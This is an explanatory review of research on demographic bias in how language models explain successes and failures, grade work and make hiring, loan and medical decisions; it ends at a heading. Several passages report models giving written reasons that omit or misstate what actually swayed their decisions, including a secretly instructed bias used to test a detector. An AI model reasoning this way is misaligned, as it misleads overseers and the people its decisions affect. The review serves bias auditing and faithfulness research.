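Raj and colleagues grouped their scores for individuals into cells, such as Black women's successes in education. For race, six groups, two genders, ten areas and two outcomes make 240 cells for each model. In each cell, they used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average score differed from zero by more than chance would explain. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference in 78 to 89 per cent of cells, depending on the model and on whether the cells divided people by race, religion or nationality.

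A score of zero means only that internal and external causes are equally likely, which need not be true of a fair model. These figures therefore don't show the share of cases in which the models were biased. A model that explained every success by hard work and gave everyone a score of 0.60, whatever their group, would treat people identically, yet all of its cells would be significant. A model with a score of 0.01 for men and −0.01 for women might have no significant cells, even though it treats the two groups differently.

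The order of the answer options could also push scores away from zero. The printed examples always list effort first and luck last. Language models can choose an option more often because of its position, so if the order never changed, a model that tended to choose the first option would score above zero for everybody. Correcting for the number of tests does not remove this bias, because the correction only reduces the risk of a significant result arising by chance.

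The same test works well when applied to a difference between groups. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used it on the gap between a model's ratings for two varieties of Dutch, including Straattaal, a street language associated with young people from many ethnic backgrounds. A gap of zero means that the model rated the two varieties equally, so a significant result is evidence of unequal treatment. The equivalent for explanations is to subtract one group's score from another's on the same template and test the difference.

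Raj and colleagues did this for pairs in the first version of their paper, using another standard test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank. Unfortunately, the revised version moved the comparison to an appendix and gave more prominence to the tests against zero, though they write that they place more weight on the size of effects and their consistency across models than on individual significance tests.

They also checked whether a trivial change of wording altered Llama 3.3's answers, by comparing "X, a [group]" with "X, who is [group]". The model chose the same cause for both wordings at rates that were usually between about 88 and 97 per cent. They reasonably take this as a sign of overall stability, but in sports the agreement was 94 per cent for Americans and only 80 per cent for Africans. Rewording therefore affected some groups more than others, and anyone comparing groups with a single wording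 could mistake this for a difference in how the model explains their success.

### What the score leaves out

Effort and ability count equally in d, so the score cannot distinguish the gifted Daniel from the hard-working Aisha in the earlier example. If effort gets 0.70 and ability 0.10, the score is 0.60, and it stays the same if the two figures are swapped. Raj and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest analysing stability and controllability separately. They recorded all four probabilities, so this would require no new experiment.

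The formula also treats the options as more distinct than they are. The mathematics questions were easy "for someone at her level", which partly credits her ability. The lucky winner got questions she had recently studied, so she must have put in some effort. A model that chose either explanation would lower her score even though the explanation gives her some credit for skill or preparation. The two graduate students agreed that every option matched its intended category, but they knew the four categories in advance.

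The prompts don't establish that any of the explanations is correct, so a gap between Aisha's and Daniel's scores shows unequal treatment but not which explanation is wrong.

The benchmark also restricts the model to four answers. If the question were open-ended, the model might explain that someone didn't win a prize because she never entered, an example the paper itself gives. Real appraisals and feedback are written in paragraphs, where tone and omissions also matter. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) examines written feedback on students' essays, but that feedback concerns the writing, not the causes of success. Raj and colleagues also didn't ask the models to make any decisions, so they did not test whether a model that called Aisha lucky would be less willing to promote her.

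### Whose answer is correct?

Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025), in *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, filled one of these gaps. They used problems with known answers and asked models to make a choice or give a mark. They didn't ask why anyone had succeeded, so their work measures decisions rather than explanations. They use "attribution bias" for their first effect, which concerns how models decide which student wrote an answer. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same phrase for how accurately models match quotations to their authors.

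The assignment test shows a model two students' answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, and asks whether each came from a white, Black or Asian student. In one example, a child has 140 goats and a friend has 40 more than that. One student gives the correct total, 320, and the other gives 180. Zhou and Di Eugenio used 100 questions each from mathematics, coding and common-sense reasoning, choosing only questions the model could reliably solve. They shuffled the order of the answers and of the groups.

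For each group $g$, they compared its share of correct answers with its share of wrong ones, and reported the largest difference:

$$\max_{g}\,\big[P(g \mid \text{correct}) - P(g \mid \text{wrong})\big]$$

If a model assigned 60 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones to Asian students, that group's difference would be 20 points. When the subtraction is reversed, the group with the largest difference is the one the model most associated with wrong answers. The table shows both results when the options named the groups directly.

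| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct | Asian 14 | White 60 | White 14 | White 22 | White 36 |
| Mathematics, wrong | Black 21 | Black 36 | Black 20 | Black 28 | Black 38 |
| Coding, correct | Asian 57 | Asian 10 | Asian 18 | Asian 28 | Asian 22 |
| Coding, wrong | White 46 | Black 10 | Black 28 | Black 42 | White 16 |
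| Common sense, correct | White 40 | White 12 | Asian 19 | White 8 | White 14 |
| Common sense, wrong | Asian 23 | Black 10 | Black 25 | Black 16 | Black 10 |

Black students were the group most associated with wrong answers in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and never the group most associated with correct ones. This pattern is much more consistent than any in Raj and colleagues' results. Gender effects were usually smaller and went in both directions. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini assigned more correct answers to women on all three tasks, while Llama assigned more to men.

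The smallest values in the table deserve little weight. Zhou and Di Eugenio write that random assignment should give a value of zero, but each value is the largest of three differences, so it would almost always be positive even under random assignment. With 100 questions and three groups, a model that chose at random would average about 7 points. Values of 8 or 10 are therefore close to what chance would produce, while values of 30 or more are far above it.

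The larger figures may also exaggerate how strong the association is. Unless they refused altogether, the models could not say that an arithmetic answer gives no clue to a student's race. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so a model always gave its most probable answer. A model that preferred one group by only 51% to 49% on every question would choose that group every time. Recording the probabilities, as Raj and colleagues did, would have distinguished a slight preference from a strong one.

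The pattern was similar when the options were names typical of each group instead of labels. GPT-4o refused 14 per cent of the mathematics questions and 28 per cent of the coding questions when the options mentioned race, but no model refused when the options were names. This supports the suspicion that explicit labels trigger responses learned in safety training, while the model still acts on the same association when a name suggests the group.

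### Marking identical work

In the grading test, Zhou and Di Eugenio asked four of the models to mark the same work several times, changing only the student's stated identity each time. The models marked mathematics and coding answers right or wrong and scored essays from 1 to 6. The researchers also replaced the student's details with meaningless placeholders to estimate how often marks change for reasons unrelated to identity.

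GPT-4o gave different marks to 17 per cent of the mathematics answers when the student's race changed, 13 per cent when the gender changed, and 9 per cent when only the placeholder changed. More than half of its apparent sensitivity to race could therefore be sensitivity to any change in the text. Claude 3 Sonnet changed no more than 2 per cent of its marks for mathematics and coding. Zhou and Di Eugenio write that identity consistently changed more marks than the placeholders did, but Gemini's essay marks are an exception, changing in 10 per cent of cases with race or gender and 13 per cent with placeholders.

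The percentages for race and gender are also hard to compare. An answer counts as inconsistent if any two versions receive different marks, so a model has more chances to be inconsistent across four racial groups than across two genders.

The gaps in marks differed in direction from those in the assignment test. They were clearest in essays, where three of the four models tended to give a Hispanic student higher marks than an Asian student for the same text. GPT-4o and Llama did so for 13 per cent of essays and Claude for 7 per cent. Gemini tended to give white authors higher marks than Asian ones. In mathematics, GPT-4o's largest racial gap favoured Black students over white ones, though it was not statistically significant. GPT-4o had associated Black students with wrong answers when guessing who wrote them. A stereotype in a model's guesses about authorship may therefore not carry over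 to its marks.

Zhou and Di Eugenio also tested whether a model becomes fairer when it has to give reasons. They compared prompts that asked for no reasons, reasons of fewer than 100 words, and reasons of more than 200 words. Giving reasons generally reduced the bias in assigning answers, but longer reasons did not reliably reduce it more. Llama's choices became closer to random, GPT-4o refused more often, and Gemini sometimes wrote that race was irrelevant but still assigned the answers in a biased way.

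For marking, written reasons made almost no difference. In one case, a student correctly solves 19 − 3 = 2 + r, finding that r is 14. When the student was called Emily, the model gave full marks and explained each step. When she was called Ebony, it gave zero, explaining that she had wrongly answered 14 when the correct answer was 14. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can write out its reason and still give a bad mark. A teacher who read the reason would at least notice that something was wrong.

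### Evidence from newer models

All the models in *Veracity Bias and Beyond* date from 2024 or earlier. As of December 2026, neither that study nor Raj and colleagues' benchmark seems to have a published replication on newer models, even though the benchmark's code and data have been released. Researchers have since tested how newer models assign responsibility and how they treat different groups, but not both together.

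Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of explanations in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They wrote descriptions of 200 failures by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in which either the agent or its circumstances could be at fault. For example, a program might have timed out because of bad code or a slow server. Each model explained every failure twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

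In the 100 failures that involved two agents, the role changed GPT-5.1's explanation in 26 cases, GPT-5's in 33 and DeepSeek-V3.2's in 39. In those cases, the model usually blamed circumstances when playing the agent and blamed the agent when playing the reviewer. In another 100 failures, where an agent had worked with a human user, GPT-5.1 changed its explanation in only 6 cases and blamed the agent from both points of view in the other 94. GPT-5.1 had written the descriptions, which may have affected how it read them.

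This experiment shows that explanations from models released in late 2025 can still depend on a detail that has no bearing on the cause. It did not vary anyone's race or gender, so it provides no direct evidence about Daniel and Aisha. Li and colleagues also did not report how often the models changed their answers when the role stayed the same, so part of the effect may be ordinary variation.

They also built tasks in which the cause of a failure was known. An agent had to answer a question from documents that another program had found. The cause was external if the documents lacked the necessary facts, and internal if the facts were there and the answer was still wrong. Given the options "internal", "external" and "no failure", QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, correctly classified 55 per cent of cases on financial questions and 35 per cent on database questions. A benchmark about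 people's successes and failures could likewise build known causes into its descriptions.

Models can also be assessed by how closely they agree with human judges. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models' judgments of responsibility and blame with people's, in two languages, and looks inside the models for the factors from attribution theory. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues asked ten models how responsible each member of a team was for a shared result. People judged by effort, including the effort that someone could have made. The models' judgments depended mainly on force, roughly how much each person had contributed, and differed more from people's when the team had failed. A model might therefore give a weak team member who tries as hard as she can more of the blame than a human colleague would. Matching human judgments would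 not make a model fair, because people's explanations also vary with race and gender.

Other researchers have varied identity without asking models to explain causes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) resembles the assignment test. Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out which of several answers a teenager had written. Some made severe errors with high confidence, but the test used only three items on a single topic and concerned age alone. In a small demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a GPT model gave the same third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt called its author "White" than when it called the author "Black", though one essay is too little to establish a pattern.

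The larger studies do not show marginalised groups consistently doing worse. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of students with a stated identity to their ratings of someone identified only as "a student". When models rated whether a student was gifted, African American boys scored 0.56 points above this baseline and Asian girls 0.52 points above it. Low-income students scored up to 0.59 points below it on planning for graduation. When the description was vaguely negative, nearly every group scored above the baseline, so the models were more lenient when given almost any information about the student's identity.

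*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, comes closest to measuring blame. Its experiments presented models with a man and a woman, then swapped their genders. Most models chose the woman slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans. The choices were close to even when models had to pick someone to lay off, evict or blame for a failed project. The models did not have to explain why the project had failed, so the results don't show whether they would have explained men's and women's failures differently, for example by calling the men careless and the women incapable.

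## How a model's explanation relates to its decision

A model that attributes Aisha's exam mark to luck may or may not be less likely to give her a place in the advanced class. To find out, a researcher has to collect both the model's explanations and its decisions for the same matched pairs. The identity cue can change both, only the explanation, only the decision, or neither.

| Explanation | Decision | Example |
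|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model calls Daniel talented and admits him, but calls Aisha lucky and rejects her. |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model calls both students talented and admits both. |
| Stays the same | Changes | The model calls both students talented but admits only Daniel. |
| Changes | Stays the same | The model calls Daniel talented and Aisha lucky but admits both. |

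An auditor who checks only a model's explanations or only its admissions can miss unequal treatment, because the model might call both students talented but admit only Daniel, or admit both but call Aisha lucky.

An identity cue can also change a model's explanation without being mentioned in it. A model can attribute Aisha's success to luck without mentioning her gender, or mention her gender and still attribute her success to talent. Most research on models' written reasons checks only for mentions of the cue, so it can miss a change in the cause the model gives.

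### Decisions that change for unstated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could write plausible reasoning for a biased answer and leave out what had biased it. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models, trained to reason at length, also followed hints without acknowledging them.

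In experiments like these, the researcher has to guess in advance what might influence the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this step and tested seven models from 2025 on deciding which job applicants to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit to university.

For each task, the researchers showed a language model 30 applications, without the tested model's answers, and had it propose features that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or formal writing. A program then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the feature and one that removed or reversed it. Another model discarded 42 per cent of the features because their two versions also differed in other ways. For each remaining feature, the tested model made decisions on both versions of about 200 applications, then on more if the feature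 still looked promising.

A feature counted as an unstated influence if it pushed decisions in a consistent direction and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs in which the decision changed. Dismissing the feature as irrelevant counted as citing it, but simply repeating it did not.

The statistical check, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Let $D^+$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the feature, $D^-$ the number in which it accepts only the version without it, and $n$ the total number of pairs. The size of the effect and the test statistic are:

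$$\Delta = \frac{D^+ - D^-}{n} \qquad\qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(D^+ - D^-)^2}{D^+ + D^-}$$

In an invented example, a model judges 2,500 pairs of loan applications. It approves only the version with the feature in 160 pairs and only the version without it in 70. The difference is 90 pairs out of 2,500, an effect of 3.6 percentage points. The test statistic is about 35, well above the threshold of 3.84 for a single test at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Random variation would change about as many decisions in each direction, so it is very unlikely to produce this imbalance. Arcuschin and colleagues also divided the 5 per cent threshold by the number of features they tested, to correct for multiple testing.

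The test can't detect a model's sensitivity to a feature if the feature changes its decisions equally often in each direction. In the example, the decision changes in 230 pairs, a flip rate of 9.2 per cent. If 115 of those changes had gone each way, the flip rate would be the same but the effect would be zero.

The table shows how many of the seven models had unstated gender and race effects, and how large the effects were in percentage points.

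| Task | Applications | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race effect favoured the minority group, which is the opposite of what the human studies of attribution would suggest. However, the hiring task used only one job description, for a software engineer, so the results don't show how the models would treat applicants for nursing or construction jobs. About a third of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues detected have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero, so the weaker ones need replication.

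The program also found influences that nobody had thought to test on these tasks. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone or by people with good English. An audit that changed only names and pronouns would miss these influences.

Two loan applications were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income. It approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the debts. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses in which the decision changed.

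In this case, Claude's explanation changed along with its decision. Anyone who compared the two responses would notice that Claude treated the same debts as more serious in one than in the other. But a real applicant receives only one response, and each is reasonable by itself.

Models differ in how openly they discuss identity. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5 per cent of its responses to unaltered applications, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. The program found no unstated influences on Grok's university admissions decisions, mostly because Grok mentioned demographics so often that the program filtered those features out. Grok's openness makes it more transparent but not necessarily fairer, since it sometimes argued that an applicant "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it tended to mention an applicant's background and call it irrelevant. The program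 counts both kinds of statement as citing the feature, although only the first acknowledges that the feature mattered.

Training a model to reason at length does not seem to make its explanations reveal more of what influenced its decisions. QwQ-32B, which has had such training, had the same number of unstated influences on its loan decisions as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without it.

To test their program, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to favour certain features, either secretly or openly. The program detected 85 per cent of the secret biases and correctly filtered out all the open ones. It is therefore more likely to miss an unstated influence than to falsely report one, at least for biases as deliberate as these.

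### Mentioning identity without acting on it

A model can also mention identity when its choices barely depend on it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to pick the better of two texts and give a short reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative pieces. Below the texts, they added invented labels for the writers, such as "Black" and "white", then swapped the labels and asked again.

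On the factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 25 per cent of its reasons and Qwen3-235B did so in 46 per cent. Swapping the labels caused no net change in Gemma's preferences and shifted Qwen's by only 3 points, towards the text labelled "white". The other four models never mentioned ethnicity on this task.

The same experiment produced every other combination of mentions and shifts, as this selection from the results shows.

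| Label | Model | Texts | Reasons mentioning the label | Net shift in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Gemma 3 27B | Factual | 25% | None |
| Ethnicity | Qwen3-235B | Factual | 46% | 3 points towards "white" |
| Date | Qwen3-235B | Factual | 57% | 32 points towards "2025" |
| Date | Claude 3 Haiku | Creative | 0% | 71 points towards "2025" |
| Education | Qwen3-235B | Creative | 13% | 74 points towards "educated" |
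| Gender | GPT-4o | Factual | 0% | 2 points towards "male" |

How often a model mentions a label is thus a poor guide to how much the label affects its decisions. Qwen mentioned ethnicity on factual answers, where ethnicity hardly affected its choices, far more often than it mentioned education on the creative texts, where education had a very large effect.

But the result for ethnicity is weaker than it looks. Marioriyad and colleagues describe their measure as the share of choices that changed, but they calculated a net figure, which is how often the model chose the first text under one arrangement of labels minus how often it did so under the other. If ten choices moved towards the "Black" label and ten towards the "white" one, the result would be zero. Gemma may therefore have changed some of its choices without favouring either group overall.

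Counting mentions also doesn't show what the model wrote about ethnicity. It could have treated the label as a mark of authority or described it as irrelevant. The answer format put the choice before the reason, so the reason probably came too late to affect the choice.

In healthcare, a model's triage decision can change with a postcode without the explanation mentioning it, but its answers about drug safety can also openly cite the patient's identity. In hiring, the explanation can use different words about warmth or agency while the recommendation stays the same.

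### Explanations and decisions in courts and hospitals

If an identity cue changes both a model's explanation and its decision, the change in explanation may have caused the change in decision, or the cue may have changed each separately. Researchers who study people have faced the problem of telling these possibilities apart for decades.

Before a court sentences a young offender, a probation officer often writes a report on the offender's background, the likelihood of another offence and the appropriate sentence. Bridges and Steen (1998), in *Racial Disparities in Official Assessments of Juvenile Offenders*, analysed 233 of these reports on cases from 1990 and 1991 in three counties of a western American state. The officers gave markedly different causes for the crimes of white and minority youths. These differences helped to explain differences in the officers' estimates of the risk of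 reoffending and in the sentences they recommended, even after Bridges and Steen adjusted for the legally relevant facts of each case.

This fits attribution theory, since an officer who blames a burglary on the youth's character, a stable cause, will expect more burglaries. But the explanation, the risk estimate and the recommendation all appeared in the same report. An officer could have settled on a harsh sentence first and then described the youth in a way that justified it. The reports can't show which came first, because nobody changed the explanation to see whether the recommendation would change too.

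*Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market* (Sarsons, 2017) has better evidence on what happens after a success or failure, but no explanations. Sarsons used American Medicare records from 2008 to 2012 to study how physicians changed their referrals to a surgeon after an unusually good or bad outcome. She matched male and female surgeons who had performed the same procedure on similar patients. According to *After a patient death, referring physicians shun female surgeons* (Becker's Hospital Review), a bad outcome meant that the patient died within a week of surgery, and a good one meant that a patient from the riskiest 1 per cent survived and did not return to hospital within a month.

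| Outcome | Referrals to a female surgeon | Referrals to a male surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Patient died | Fell by 34% | Stagnated slightly |
| High-risk patient survived | Rose by 70% | Doubled |

After a female surgeon's patient died, the referring physician also became less likely to start sending patients to other women in the same specialty, but a death under a male surgeon had no such effect on referrals to other men. The gap was largest among physicians who had only recently begun referring patients to the surgeon. Similarly, race differences in Hamilton and Lordan's review were smaller when supervisors knew a manager well.

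Sarsons considered whether men operate on sicker patients, which would make a death under a male surgeon less informative. For this to explain her results, the men's patients would have to be 70 percentage points riskier in ways the records don't show, which is implausible. She also found that a patient's death predicted a surgeon's future patient deaths no better for female surgeons than for male surgeons.

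Sarsons suggests that the physicians relied on stereotypes to interpret surprising results, blaming a woman's failure on her ability and dismissing her success as chance. But she inferred this from their referrals, and nobody asked the physicians why the patients had died. The referrals could also fit ordinary learning from evidence if the physicians had started with mistaken beliefs about how ability varies among male and female surgeons.

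### Testing whether the explanation causes the decision

Researchers can run an experiment on language models that would be nearly impossible with physicians or probation officers. They can ask a model to explain Daniel's mark and Aisha's, remove the names and pronouns from the explanations, and swap them. The model then decides about Aisha after reading the explanation it wrote for Daniel, and vice versa. Because the researchers vary identity and explanation separately, they can measure the effect of each on the decision.

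Statisticians call this causal mediation analysis, and the explanation is the mediator, the step through which an effect may pass. Let $Y(a, m)$ be the decision for person $a$ with explanation $m$, where $a$ is 0 for Daniel and 1 for Aisha, and let $M(a)$ be the explanation the model writes for that person. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), which applies the method to race and loan denials, defines the two parts as follows:

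$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs. The direct effect compares Aisha with Daniel when both have Daniel's explanation, so only identity differs. The indirect effect keeps Aisha's identity and replaces Daniel's explanation with her own. The two effects add up to the total difference between the students. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that if the direct effect is small, most of the total effect can be interpreted as passing through the mediator, here the explanation.

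Suppose a model recommends the students for the advanced class at these rates. The numbers are invented.

| Student | With Daniel's explanation ("talent") | With Aisha's explanation ("luck") |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 70% | 60% |
| Aisha | 64% | 50% |

In ordinary use, Daniel gets a place 70 per cent of the time with his own explanation, and Aisha gets one 50 per cent of the time with hers, so the total effect is −20 points. With Daniel's explanation, Aisha would get a place 64 per cent of the time. The direct effect is therefore 64 − 70 = −6 points, and the indirect effect is 50 − 64 = −14 points. By this calculation, 14 of the 20 points of Aisha's disadvantage, or 70 per cent, come through the explanation.

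The share of the gap that the explanation accounts for depends on the order of the comparison. Calling Daniel lucky lowers his rate by 10 points, while calling Aisha lucky lowers hers by 14. If the researcher started with Daniel and changed the explanation before the identity, the indirect and direct effects would each be −10, so the explanation would account for only half the gap. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates, not just a percentage.

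The four patterns in the first table can also hide more than one mechanism. If the explanation lowered Aisha's chances by 8 points and her identity raised them by 8, decisions about her would match those about Daniel on average, but the swap would reveal both effects.

The swap also has practical difficulties. Two explanations may differ in length and tone as well as in the cause they give, so the swap measures the effect of the whole text. To isolate the attribution, the researcher would have to change only a phrase, such as "because of a gift for mathematics" to "because the right questions came up". But hand-edited reasoning can give misleading results. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that inserting sentences the model would probably not have written had small and unstable effects on its decisions, while sentences sampled from the model in that context had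 larger effects.

### What researchers have found in language models

Macar and colleagues ran this kind of swap on a language model, using answer hints instead of identity cues. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They picked 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of its reasoning into a new prompt with the same question but no hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

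The more of the old reasoning Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen a hint. On this view, the reasoning helps produce the answer, even though it doesn't mention the hint that skewed it.

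*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) compares the direct effect of several kinds of hint on a model's answer with their indirect effect through the written reasoning. The indirect effect was sometimes larger when the hint was a professor's opinion. When the hint was hidden in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, and for Qwen-3-32B the indirect effect was negative, so the reasoning moved the model away from the hinted answer.

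The closest test with identity cues did not include a swap. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, eight versions of a hiring prompt for an IT job that differed only in the applicant's name. They chose prompts on which the model's answers varied a lot and collected 500 responses for each name. They grouped similar sentences from the reasoning and compared how often each kind appeared for a Black woman and for a white man.

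The model's reasoning differed between the two, and the differences tended to match the decisions. For example, remarks that the applicant was overqualified made a rejection much more likely. On average across the eight prompts, the kinds of sentence in the reasoning accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect, and this was statistically significant for five of the prompts. This suggests that most of the effect passed through the written reasoning.

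However, the 77.5 per cent comes from a regression, which measures how sentences and decisions vary together. Macar and colleagues did not test what happens when reasoning about a white man is put into a prompt about a Black woman. The name might have already inclined the model towards a decision, and the model might then have written sentences to match, as a probation officer might. The sentences were also general remarks on whether the applicant suited the job, and did not attribute past success to talent or luck.

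*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models, most from 2024, on questions designed to elicit stereotypes, such as who committed a crime when the text doesn't say. Biased reasoning and biased answers were only moderately correlated, with correlations below 0.6. Inserting biased reasoning made the models' answers more biased, and inserting unbiased reasoning made them less so. Reasoning from another model helped less than the model's own. The study did not separate the effect of the reasoning from that of identity.

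A name can change a model's reasoning, and reasoning can change a decision. Neither result shows how much of a name's effect on a decision comes through the cause the model gives for someone's success. Measuring this would require the full swap, with explanations like those Raj and colleagues collected.

### When someone else reads the explanation

An explanation that had no influence on the model's decision can still influence the next reader. Suppose a model admits both students to the advanced class but writes in Aisha's file that she "did well on an easy exam". A year later, a teacher uses the file to choose candidates for a scholarship. Removing Aisha's name then would not help, because the file already contains the unfavourable explanation.

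Companies increasingly pass one model's summary to a second model that ranks candidates or drafts a decision. The experiments with hints show that this can pass on the influence of a cue, since the copied reasoning still shifted the answer after the hint was removed. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses the same method on medical questions and explains that if the new prompt contains no misleading cue, any remaining shift must come through the copied text. In both cases the model was continuing its own reasoning, so a different model reading a finished summary might respond less strongly.

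The best evidence on human readers concerns recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 American adults screen résumés for 16 jobs. Each participant had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview. Four of the men were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without advice and then with recommendations from a simulated AI system, which the researchers set to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

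Each participant picked three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose more men from one group than from the other. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Advice | AI recommendations favouring white men | People who chose more white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white men | 74% | 75% |
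| Moderate bias towards other men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white men | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards other men | 0% | 9% |

People followed severely biased advice about 90 per cent of the time for these jobs and about 85 per cent for low-status ones. When the bias was moderate, their choices nearly matched the system's. In some conditions, even participants who called the advice poor moved towards it, so a reviewer's scepticism is not a reliable safeguard.

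The study's design made the system's advice easy to accept. The four qualified men were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the system choose among them, and four minutes left little time to form a separate opinion. A recruiter with a clearly stronger candidate might resist the advice more. The participants came from an online survey platform, and many had little hiring experience.

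Wilson and colleagues varied whom the system recommended, not the reasons it gave. To test the effect of the reasons, a researcher would keep the recommendation the same and change only whether the note with it attributed the candidate's record to skill or luck. It's hard to predict whether a written reason would make people more or less likely to follow the recommendation. Wilson and colleagues cite some experiments in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI advice, and others in which the benefit depended on the kind of explanation.

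## Healthcare: triage, treatment and medical advice

A diagnosis explains a patient's symptoms, so attribution is part of medical care from the first appointment. A doctor may attribute chest pain to a blocked artery or to anxiety. If the patient is no better a month later, the doctor may blame the drug, or blame the patient for not taking it. These explanations lead to different care. A patient whose doctor suspects anxiety may never get a heart scan, and one whose doctor thinks she skips her tablets may be told to take them regularly when she needs a different drug.

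*Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk* cites research suggesting that physicians are more likely to see men's symptoms as physical and women's as psychosocial. The internal–external score would not capture this difference, because heart disease and anxiety are both causes within the patient. Not taking medicine fits Weiner's scheme better because it resembles low effort.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have asked models why patients from different groups did or didn't recover. The healthcare sentences in Raj and colleagues' benchmark are about doctors' successes and failures. Most research on patients measures models' decisions, such as how urgently someone needs care. A few studies also recorded summaries, diagnoses or reasons, which are closer to explanations.

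### Summaries and advice

Before an English local authority arranges long-term care, a social worker writes a description of the person's needs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of 617 older people in London and used Llama 3 to write a second version of each with the gender changed. He left out notes that would describe a different situation if the pronouns changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence. Two models from 2019 and two from 2024, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, then summarised both versions.

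Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences in tone, topics or wording. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative and included more about physical and mental health, while its summaries of women more often played down their needs. The negative tone could help men, because local authorities allocate care according to need.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health* reports one case from Rickman's study in which Gemma described a man's cognitive decline and fracture risk in objective language, but softened the same facts about a woman into emotional sensitivity and anxiety. This closely resembles the habit of attributing women's physical complaints to emotion. However, Rickman measured tone and counted words, so his results don't show how often Gemma changed the stated cause of a problem. He also didn't test whether social workers would offer less care after reading the women's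 summaries.

GPT-3.5, an earlier model, invented parts of patients' histories. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* examined 200 of the model's patient reports and found bias in how 16 of them restated the patient's information. In one example, the model added a safari trip in South Africa to the histories of Black male patients, which might lead a doctor to look for a tropical infection. In 21 reports, the diagnosis differed significantly with the patient's race or ethnicity.

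Advice to patients can also vary in how easy it is to read. *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) used Llama-3-8B to generate 42,000 replies to medical questions from patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. Replies to Indigenous and intersex patients were longer and harder to read. But even the replies to men scored above grade 22 on a readability scale based on US school years, so features such as long lists may have distorted the scores.

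### When the diagnosis changes with the patient

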